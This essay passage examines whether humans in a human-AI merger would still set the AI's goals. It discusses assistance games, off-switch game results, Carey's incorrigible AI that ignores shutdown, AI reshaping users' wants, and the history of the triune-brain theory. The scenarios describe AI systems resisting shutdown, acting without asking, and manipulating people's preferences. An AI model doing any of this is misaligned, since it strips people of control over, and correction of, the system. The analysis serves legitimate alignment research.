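A much better reply is that the limbic system doesn't do anything to set goals either, at least in Musk's account. It produces hunger, and the cortex works out what would help. If that is enough to make the limbic system the source of will, an AI that reads the novelist correctly should be enough to make her the source too. Her wants still determine what the AI does, because if she had really longed to finish, it would have seen that and helped her finish.

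This reply saves the claim that humans would supply the AI's wants, but only if the AI keeps checking what they want and can still conclude that it was wrong. Hunger comes back several times a day, and the cortex can't settle it permanently by learning what hunger is like. If an AI worked out the novelist's wants in March and then stopped checking, it would be following a record of her, and it would make no difference if she changed her mind in April. She would then have been the boot loader, with no continuing role. Even if the AI did keep checking, her role would mostly be to be monitored, like a patient whose temperature a nurse takes every four hours.

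*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, gives people more to do. In its account, fusion works best when human judgement about what is worthwhile and machine-scale computation each do what the other cannot. The novelist would read the drafts and say which one was alive. This division of labour is attractive, but it depends heavily on the AI being unable to make that judgement itself. If the AI could reliably predict her verdicts, it would have no practical need to ask for them, but whether it could is again something to test.

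A kinder AI might ask what the novelist would want if she understood her situation better. Yampolskiy quotes a version of this idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI should start from "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The AI thinks that the book will never be very good, that she would be prouder of a memoir, and that her children will leave home in three years. It judges that she would set the novel aside if she knew all this, so it begins to help her lose interest.

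But there are many ways to be better informed. She might give up if she first learned how few copies most first novels sell, but go on if she first read the letters of a novelist who succeeded after thirty rejections. Both would be true, and her reaction might depend on which came first or how tired she was. The AI also has to decide which of her traits are mistakes to correct. Her stubbornness about the book could be a failure to face facts or the trait she most values in herself. There may be no single answer to what she would want if she knew more. If there are several, the AI chooses her goal when it picks one of them.

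Advocates can point out that people already direct experts whose work they don't understand. A patient chooses to have an operation she couldn't perform, and the head of a software company may not be able to write software. Some experts correct their clients' wishes, as when a doctor refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a virus, and the clients are usually glad later.

A patient can set the goal of getting well without understanding how her doctor will achieve it. Musk's critics sometimes write as if ignorance of the means were enough to disqualify people from setting goals. But the patient knows what being well is like, can tell within a fortnight whether she is, and can consult a second doctor who doesn't work for the first. The law also makes some professionals fiduciaries, with a duty to act in the client's interest. The novelist who has lost interest in her novel, by contrast, has nothing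 to complain of, because from her side nothing went wrong. Doctors are experts on how to get well, but a doctor who decided what patients should want from life, and then arranged for them to want it, would be a worrying precedent for the merger.

The comparison with employers has a similar limit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which politicians still officially make the decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law currently is. An employer who depends on staff to explain what the choices are, as well as to carry them out, has much less power than their formal position suggests.

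The AI could tell the novelist what it thinks and leave the decision to her, as a good friend would. This is probably the best an advocate can do, and it would give her a real veto. But the AI would again be relying on what she says she wants, and this time it would have chosen what she hears before she says it.

Critics tend to consider the three kinds of want one at a time, but people who look after each other use all three and check each against the others. A wife may plan a birthday party that her husband says he doesn't want, then cancel it when she sees his face. So the argument shows that telling an AI to serve its person isn't enough to fill the role, but not that every arrangement would leave it empty. Musk says little more than that the AI should serve its person. Some ways of serving people don't start from their wants. Yampolskiy mentions a longer list by the philosopher Iason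 Gabriel that includes well-being, and an AI that served the novelist's well-being could in principle ignore her opinions about the novel.

### Humans who work for ants

The novelist could understand all of her options if someone explained them to her. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers what happens when explanation is impossible in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines humans who do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts rather than a human idea of good ant care. He assumes that the humans obey, so any failure comes from the ants' guidance. The story is told as seven short memoirs by the humans.

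In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their ant colonies and spear anteaters, which gives them deep satisfaction. They never look into anything beyond these tasks, so when a disease starts killing the ants, they don't know what to do. The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they feel satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the ants to spear them. Some of the anteaters eat ants before they are speared. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

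The next three memoirs restrict the humans so that nothing like this happens. In one, they may study whatever they like but may act for the ants only in the old ways. They identify a deadly fungus, but the colonies still collapse. In another, they may only pass on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infection to them. In the third, they may act on their own theories as long as the ants would recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and they again fail to stop the fungus.

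In the sixth memoir, the ants' way of life is sacred, so the humans may do anything to protect it except change it. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants stay at home and never learn what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different ant hills, but the arrangement rules this out.

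The last memoir comes closest to corrected wants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it concluded that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council gave up asking the ants about such things long ago. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because an ant that could understand relativity would be a different kind of creature. He says that settling for maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain would reflect the Council's views about what is good for ants more than anything the ants desire.

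Humans can't save the ants from the fungus if they may do only what the ants' concepts allow. Once humans are free to do more, the ants' guidance no longer determines what happens.

Conitzer explicitly leaves cyborgs out of his argument, so an advocate of merging might call it irrelevant. A merger could make the ants cleverer, and if an implant let them understand infection, they could ask for the antifungal themselves. This is a good reply for Sutskever's version of the merger, but Musk can't use it without giving up part of the limbic-system analogy.

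Musk could instead reply that a crude want can guide a clever servant through options that the source of the want could never imagine, as long as the source can register the results. Hunger can do this because the limbic system can register a full stomach. On this view, the ants needed only a signal for "the colony is doing well", and humans who served that signal would have been free to use the antifungal. But the anteater farms also came from serving a signal. The cortex has done something similar with diet cola, which satisfies a taste for sugar without supplying any. And no ant has a feeling that the Council could use to decide whether to put it on a spaceship.

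How serious the comprehension problem is depends on the goal. The novelist may have no idea how the AI found her an ideal publisher, but she knows what a published novel is and whether she is pleased to have one. Her guidance is much less useful on the choices a superintelligence would add, such as whether to copy her mind, or choices people have no words for yet.

Conitzer considers several reasons why AI might not leave people in the position of ants. One is that it might understand each subject only a little better than a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, so people could still contribute with enough effort and help. He is sceptical, because humans arrived so recently that it would be odd if they were already near the limit of understanding, and because people still find quantum physics unintuitive after a century.

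Another possibility Conitzer raises fits Musk's analogy better. An AI might surpass people at everything except knowing what it is like to be human, and so need them as a source of information about human experience. But Conitzer adds that people might be able to supply enough of that information at the start, which would leave them with no continuing role.

### A cortex that could live alone

A hunger striker can overrule hunger for weeks, but cannot keep planning after the body dies. An AI that could keep running after its person died would not have this limit, even if it began by wanting exactly what the person wanted.

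Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They say that states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because they depend on human work and thought to function. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their nearest example of such a society is the rentier state, which lives on something like oil revenue instead of taxes and so can be less attentive to its citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. AI could take over the roles of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers.

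Kulveit and colleagues write about institutions rather than implants, but their reasoning also applies to a merged AI. If the AI needed nothing from its person except goals, it would be like a government funded by oil rather than taxes. The person could still give instructions, and the AI might follow them, but it would lose nothing if it stopped. They also argue that society as a whole can drift away from what humans want even while each AI follows its own instructions. If they are right, billions of loyal AIs would not guarantee the outcome that Musk expects from adding up everyone's will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Musk's scenario makes the same assumption, so this objection doesn't help him much.

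Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture shapes what people want, so human wants have never come purely from inside. An advocate could argue that if people count as the source of their goals despite the influence of parents, priests and advertisers, perhaps they would still count despite the influence of an AI. Whether a shaped want is still a person's own is a separate question, but AI influence could differ from earlier cultural influence in a way that affects survival. Until now, culture has needed living people to carry it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put some limit on the damage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology carried by AIs would not have that limit.

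Yampolskiy goes further and predicts that the human part of a merger would become a bottleneck as the AI improved and the brain didn't, and would eventually be removed or bypassed. He thinks the human would by then have nothing of value to offer. This assumes that the human is there to help with the thinking. Musk's point is that the limbic system contributes very little thinking and yet remains alongside the cortex, so slowness alone is no reason for removal. Yampolskiy's argument also requires that the AI could get its goals from somewhere else.

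An AI could probably keep pursuing a goal after the person who set it had died. Russell explains that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. An AI set on finishing a novel would have that reason, but it would have no such reason to keep the novelist alive unless she was part of the goal. If she died, it could finish the book from her notes. In one sense she would still be supplying the goal, as people do when they leave a will, but she could no longer revise it.

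Advocates can fairly say that dependence isn't the only source of loyalty. Many people look after elderly parents they no longer depend on. An AI that really wanted what its person wanted would have no motive to abandon them, even if it could survive alone. The survival objection therefore shows only that the merger would lack a safeguard that the brain has, and that more would depend on getting the AI's goals right at the beginning and keeping them right.

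Engineers might try to restore the safeguard by building an AI that shuts down when its person dies. Russell would expect a superintelligent system to have anticipated the shutdown and taken steps to prevent it. Even if the mechanism worked, it would give the AI a reason to keep the person alive, perhaps in a coma, but no reason to listen to them.

This also suggests that shared death doesn't fully explain why the cortex goes along with the limbic system. It may explain why the arrangement evolved, but people usually eat because they are hungry, not because they have calculated that they would otherwise die. Hunger is hard to ignore, and they can't decide to stop feeling it. The novelist's wishes would have that kind of hold on the AI only if they reached it as something it could neither ignore nor switch off.

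## The case that the role can be protected by design

Russell thinks engineers could make human wishes drive an AI somewhat as hunger drives the cortex. He and colleagues at Berkeley have proposed building an AI that aims only to satisfy a person's goals but starts out unsure what they are. Such an AI would have a reason to watch the person, ask questions and leave its off switch alone. If this works, whether humans really set the goals in a merger would depend on how the AI was designed.

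### The assistance game

The proposal relies on the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's goals without initially knowing them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game for two players, a human and a robot. It starts with a randomly chosen parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's actions. They then receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot can do well only by working out what the human wants and helping with it.

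The assistance game assumes what Musk's argument needs, an AI with no wants that compete with its person's. The robot also doesn't copy the person's wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it should learn from people's morning behaviour that they often want coffee, without wanting coffee itself. Building such an AI is much harder than assuming one, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an AI to pursue a human's goals as a difficult open problem.

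A person in an assistance game has a reason to teach the robot what she wants, unlike the limbic system in Musk's analogy, which doesn't adjust signals such as hunger to make them clearer to the cortex. In one example, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw her do this might well make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, as a hint that the robot should make both.

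Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the players can act optimally by considering only the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. Apart from changing the world herself, the person can influence the robot only through that belief, so she loses this influence once the robot is certain about θ, as Russell warned.

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method up to about 10^400 possible goals in a setting like the building game Minecraft. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives strategies that a robot can compute as it works, which are exact when one step is enough to settle what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn over many rounds. Their average shortfall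 from a benchmark of about 63 per cent of the best score shrinks towards zero. The model is therefore no longer purely theoretical, though the goal of a particular building is much simpler than what people want from their lives.

### Why an unsure AI would keep its off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

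Let U be the action's value to the person. The robot doesn't know U, but if it acts at once, it expects E[U], the average over the possibilities it considers. If it waits for a person who never makes a mistake, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so it can't be worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

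Suppose the AI is considering whether to send the novelist's manuscript to a publisher. It estimates a 0.6 probability that this would be worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it would be worth −10. Sending it without asking her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting her decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always judges correctly. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that her veto prevents. An AI whose only goal was to maximize her reward would therefore have reason to let her keep the veto, even without a rule requiring it to obey her.

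Her decision has to depend on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the AI would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with an off switch triggered by lightning.

Real people fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the novelist gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. If she is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 5 and the AI should still ask. At e = 0.4, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the general problem for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

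The advantage also disappears as the AI becomes more certain. If it gives the action a probability p of being good, and p is more than a half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. So in this example the AI should defer to the novelist only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that she is less likely than the AI to be mistaken about what she wants. At p = 0.99, she would have to be wrong less than one time in a hundred. At p = 1, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10e, so the AI gains nothing by asking, even if she is never wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version, in which a robot that is certain of the goal does best by waiting only if the human is perfectly rational.

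This is a problem for a merger, because a closer connection would presumably help the AI predict her answers, and the better it predicts them, the less reason it has to wait for them. That reason disappears well before its predictions are perfect.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even rare human errors can give an AI reason to act without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks it could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she'll say yes, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth thinks misleading answers are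 widespread, since people deceive both others and themselves about what they want.

He also distinguishes learning from a person from deferring to her. Rob would never object to hearing Alice's answer, since listening has no downside in this model. But if she misled Rob two per cent of the time, he would book the hotel whichever answer she gave. An AI in a merger could likewise listen attentively to the person and then do what it had already planned.

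Advocates can reply that the AI is right not to defer to someone who is more likely to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026), drawing on work from 2017, similarly argues that an AI with a good model of an adult's underlying preferences can serve them better by acting on those preferences than by following literal instructions. But an adult merged with a superintelligence might be in much the same position as the toddler. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses an assistance game with a toddler to describe a general difficulty, which is that the helper has to be more capable than the person to help, but this makes the person a poor supervisor.

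The reply also assumes that the AI's confidence is justified. An AI unsure of human goals was appealing partly because designers wouldn't have to write down those goals correctly. But Neth points out that once the AI allows for misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its starting beliefs about the goals. Designers would then have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

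Designers could try to keep the AI permanently unsure, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More doubt made it more willing to wait, but doubt beyond what the evidence supported made it choose less well. Its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

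### What each side knows

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI may do better to act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. Running code that works is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for version 1.0 fails harmlessly on version 2.0, which is worth −1, but code for version 2.0 crashes a computer running version 1.0, which is worth −5. All four combinations are equally likely.

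If the AI always asks, her best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0. They score 5 in one case, −1 in another and 0 in the other two, which averages 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they score 3, −1, 5 and 0, which averages 7/4. So even when the person is faultless and the AI wants only what she wants, both do best if the AI sometimes acts without asking her.

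Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer without any loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Likewise, if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can make the decision alone.

This result counts against Musk's hope that a faster connection would keep people in charge. If the connection gave the AI everything in the novelist's head, her veto would become redundant, at least in this model. She could decide for herself if it instead gave her everything the AI knew, in a form she could take in, which is closer to Sutskever's version of the merger. Telling her only part of what the AI knows wouldn't reliably help, because Garber and colleagues found cases where telling the human more made the AI defer less. Their game is simplified, with only one round and no penalty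 for asking. Adding a penalty would probably reduce deference further, since an AI that was almost sure of the answer would gain very little by checking.

### Making deference unconditional

An AI that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it is sure, so designers could require it to stop when told to, however sure it is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses a game to explain why they might want this. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be in the AI's account of human goals. In half of those cases, the mistake leads the AI to do something that lowers the human's score by 50. She tells it to shut down, but it carries on, because carrying on scores better under every set of goals it considers possible. These cases reduce her expected score by 2.5, and the most she can ever gain is 2, so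 she loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

Carey then hard-codes the AI to obey the shutdown command. The human can now get a payoff of 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can avoid the situation in which the human can press the button, it does. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because it then shuts itself down even when nothing is wrong.

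Several newer proposals are meant to address such failures. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference from a small set of separate utilities and proves that they are enough in an adapted one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* shows how to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept updates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and requires that the AI neither block the off switch nor force anyone to use it.

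Unconditional deference is more like hunger than deference in the original off-switch game is, because it persists however certain the AI becomes. To ensure that the AI stops when it is wrong, its designers have to accept that it will also stop when its person is wrong. But an off switch mostly lets people interrupt the AI, so it is better support for the claim that they control the AI than for the claim that they supply its goals. The novelist will also press the switch only if she objects to something, and an AI that obeyed every command to stop could still make sure that she never wanted to give one.

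### When the AI can change the goal

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game, θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets the human's wants differ from round to round, but nature fixes them all before play begins, so the AI still can't influence them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) removes this protection by letting θ, the person's wants, change over time. Russell is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from inside the programme. In the model, the next state of the world and the person's next wants both depend on the present ones and on what the AI does. The same event can then have a different value under each set of wants the person might have, and the designers have to choose which set counts.

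Suppose the AI has five periods to spend with the novelist. It can help with her novel, which she values at 6 a period, for a total of 30. Or it can spend the first period, worth 0, changing her wants so that she values a video feed at 10 a period for the remaining four, for a total of 40. Judged by her original wants, the feed is worth only 1 a period, for a total of 4.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring such choices. To apply them all, suppose also that her wants would stay the same if the AI helped with the novel or if she had no AI. Without the AI, she would write alone, which is worth 3 a period to her, or 15 in all.

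| Way of scoring | Novel | Feed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: each period by the wants she has then | 30 | 40 | Feed |
| Final: every period by the wants she ends up with | 30 | 40 | Feed |
| Initial: every period by her original wants | 30 | 4 | Novel |
| Natural shifts: by the wants she would have had without the AI | 30 | 4 | Novel |
| Constrained real-time: as real-time, but her wants must develop as they would have without the AI | 30 | Forbidden | Novel |
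| Myopic: only the present period counts | 6 | 0 | Novel |
| Privileged: by one set of wants that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD: no set of wants she could come to have may prefer doing nothing | 30, against 15 for doing nothing | 4, against 15 for doing nothing | Novel, unless the feed-lover objects |

Real-time scoring rewards the AI for making her easier to please, even though it may look the most respectful because it uses her own judgment at every moment. The strength of this incentive depends on how far ahead the AI looks. Over two periods, the novel scores 12 and the feed scores 10. Over three, the feed leads by 20 to 18, and its lead keeps growing after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases where a person can have one of two sets of wants and can't return to the first after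 changing. If life after the change scores better on average than the best available life without it, an AI that looks far enough ahead will make the change.

Final scoring is worse because it can ignore what a person minded at the time. Suppose the novelist hated being turned towards the feed and valued the first period at −15. Real-time scoring would then give the feed 25 and choose the novel. Final scoring would still give the feed 40 if, looking back, she no longer minded. Carroll and colleagues say that this lets a system influence people without restriction. They think recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time scoring. The usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers they have already read, resembles final scoring.

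Short horizons help in this example only because turning her towards the feed has an immediate cost. If the first dose of the feed were worth 7 to her, a myopic AI would choose it over the novel. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. An AI that looked further ahead would avoid it.

The user's foresight matters too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone trying to steer a recommender towards what she really cares about. She succeeds only if she plans further ahead than a threshold, which differs between types of user. If she doesn't, the algorithm in effect aligns her to its own objective, even though she moves first.

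### Why original wants are a poor anchor

Scoring by original wants gets the novelist's case right, but it also rules out a change she would later be grateful for. Suppose the AI could introduce her to the cello instead of the video feed. It would spend one period, worth 0, getting her to try the instrument, and she would fall in love with it. She would then value playing at 10 a period, though by her original wants it would be worth only 1. These numbers are identical to those for the feed, so the AI would refuse to introduce her to the cello for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. Changing the story without changing the mathematics can make an influence look sinister or welcome, so the mathematics isn't always enough to distinguish the two.

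Original wants can also be bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on what he wanted at the start. If he began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Similarly, if the novelist had already been devoted to the feed when the AI arrived, the AI would try to keep her that way, and might bring her back if she left it to write. Asking her periodically what she wants wouldn't necessarily help, because she would keep saying that she liked the feed.

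Following someone's original wants can also make them lose those wants. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will come to dislike the life once he has it. An AI that judges outcomes by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it even after he becomes miserable and wants to stop.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is designed to avoid harming any version of the person. The AI may act only if every set of wants she could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the actions that pass, it rejects any that it could replace with one that is better by one set of wants and no worse by the others. This rules out the feed, but it may also rule out helping with the novel. The novelist could have come to love the feed. If that possible self would rate help with the novel even slightly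 below leaving the writer alone, the AI must do nothing, even though the real novelist asked for help and the other self never comes to exist.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight methods either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. That is true, but people usually can't redesign what their friends enjoy.

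### Removing the reward for changing wants

Another approach lets the AI affect a person's wants but gives it no incentive to do so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a diagram whose arrows show cause and effect. One path runs from the AI's action to the world and on to its reward, as when it helps with a chapter and the novelist is pleased. Another runs from the action to her wants and then to the reward, as when it makes her love the feed and then supplies it. They use a theorem from earlier work, which states that an AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action through that thing to its reward.

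Their method removes the second path from the AI's calculations by scoring each action as though her wants had developed independently of that action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that designers could freeze those wants as they are at the time of the decision, use a rule for how they tend to develop, or simulate what would have happened under some trustworthy default behaviour. With her wants frozen, the feed is worth 4 and the novel 30, so the AI helps with the novel.

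They illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

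This has an advantage over scoring by original wants. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short way. If a friend got the novelist interested in the cello, an AI that froze her wants again at each decision would start helping her with it, while one that scored by her original wants would keep judging the cello by what she wanted before. But the agent also takes the short way if it has knocked the person into the river by accident. In the same way, an AI that turned the novelist towards the feed by mistake would keep serving it to her.

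The method's main limit is that it doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop the change. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. The novelist's AI might have a similar effect if it drafted excellent paragraphs until she no longer wanted to write them herself. It would gain nothing from this change, but it would have no reason to prevent it either.

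The method is therefore safe only if a person's wants are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but say stability is hard to prove. Stability would be especially doubtful for someone who shared every waking thought with an AI.

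*MONA* (2025) uses the same theorem to analyse an AI that learns from the immediate result of each step and from an overseer's approval of that step. Such an AI has no incentive to control later states of the world, so it wouldn't spend a period on the novelist for the sake of the four that followed. It would still have an incentive to win the overseer's approval. In a merger, the overseer might be the novelist, and the AI would be well placed to persuade her to give it.

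Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to treating influence as something to avoid. They argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so an AI can't avoid influencing those preferences. They also criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They would let the AI try to improve a person's life, with limits on manipulation, as long as it doesn't cause too much conflict between her urges, plans and values and she can endorse the result afterwards.

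This would allow the cello, but the first two limits might also allow the feed. If the AI removed the novelist's ambition along with her interest in the book, she would feel no conflict and would endorse the result. Much would then depend on the limits on manipulation, and setting those requires a view about which changes a person may rightly accept. Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a starting point and do not specify the size of each limit.

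A merger would make it harder to measure an AI's influence on what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how someone's wants develop with the AI to how they would have developed if it had done nothing, and they admit that the second is hard to determine in practice. For a recommender system, researchers can at least imagine the user with the app closed. But if someone had been joined to an AI for twenty years, having the AI do nothing might mean shutting down half of her mind, and her wants after that would be a poor guide to what she would have wanted if she had never merged.

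## Whether the cortex really serves the limbic system

Musk's argument starts from the claim that an old limbic system supplies the brain's wants and a newer cortex works to satisfy them. This layered picture comes from a mid-twentieth-century theory that specialists in brain evolution have rejected. The narrower claim that a small, mostly inborn part of the brain trains a much larger part that learns still holds without the layers. That may be enough for the analogy, but it changes the lower part's role from supplying wants to training the part that learns.

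### Where the layers came from

The idea of a primitive brain beneath a rational one predates most of the evidence about either. *Refocusing neuroscience* (Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis, 2022) traces its modern form to the decades after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, when Herbert Spencer and others were applying evolution to society and hierarchy was central to their thinking. The English neurologist Hughlings Jackson held that higher centres in the cortex control lower ones, and that even a very civilised person who lost this control would behave more like a primitive ancestor. In 1896 the German anatomist Edinger asked readers to imagine placing a reptile's brain inside a marsupial's. He called the difference between the two the "new encephalon", and thought the old part persisted unchanged underneath it.

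"Limbic" originally described only a position. As Rajmohan and Mohandas (2007) explain in *The limbic system*, Paul Broca took the word from the Latin for "border" in 1878 and applied it to a curved rim of cortex. In 1937 James Papez proposed that emotion depends on a circuit. *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion* describes the circuit as running from the hippocampus to the hypothalamus, then through the thalamus to the cingulate cortex, and back to the hippocampus. Paul MacLean built on this circuit and coined the term "limbic system" in 1952.

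MacLean had treated traumatised soldiers in the Pacific during the Second World War, and he wanted to know how people could be so bright and yet so dumb. In 1959 he first proposed that people have three brains, a theory he later named the triune brain. In this theory, a reptilian brain handles instincts such as defending a home, a limbic one adds the emotions of mammals, and a third provides language and reason. *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, an essay from McGill University's science-communication office, credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with much of the theory's fame. Sagan heard MacLean speak in 1971 and described the idea in *The Dragons of Eden*, which won a Pulitzer Prize. The essay also cites a recent check of 20 introductory psychology textbooks, which found that most discussed how the brain evolved and almost all of those taught the lizard-brain theory.

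Jackson put the cortex in charge. MacLean, in a passage that *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes, compared the three formations to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. Musk kept the layers but had the cortex serve the limbic system, which neither account does. The triune theory therefore wouldn't have established his premise even if it had been correct.

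### What was wrong with them

The concept of the limbic system ran into problems within a few years of getting its name. MacLean had thought the system's architecture too primitive for thinking, and the hippocampus was its centrepiece. But in the mid-1950s researchers found that damage to the hippocampus severely impairs long-term memory, which is plainly a cognitive function. LeDoux (2000) adds in *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* that some anatomists extended the system down into the midbrain and others up into the neocortex, the large, mostly six-layered part of the cortex that was supposed to be its opposite. After half a century of debate, they still hadn't agreed on criteria for deciding which areas belonged to it.

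LeDoux thinks this vagueness helped the concept survive. Researchers say limbic areas produce emotion when one becomes active during an emotional task, but when one becomes active during a reasoning task, they often assume the task had some emotional undertone. Musk did much the same when he told Fridman that the desire for power was probably limbic too.

The evolutionary story was also mistaken. If MacLean's theory were right, reptiles would lack the upper layers, but by the late 1960s anatomists had found a rudimentary equivalent of the neocortex in non-mammalian vertebrates. Reptiles also have a limbic system. Pessoa and colleagues explain that all vertebrate brains develop from the same basic divisions, which evolution has enlarged, modified and reconnected. McGill OSS borrows a comparison with the elephant's trunk, which is a longer snout rather than a new organ on top of an old one.

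Embryonic development makes the division into layers look even less natural. Much of the amygdala, usually the first example given of a limbic structure, grows from the same embryonic division as the cortex. Most of the rest comes from the division that produces the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures involved in choosing actions. The origin that the amygdala partly shares with the cortex is a problem for any scheme that places it in a lower layer.

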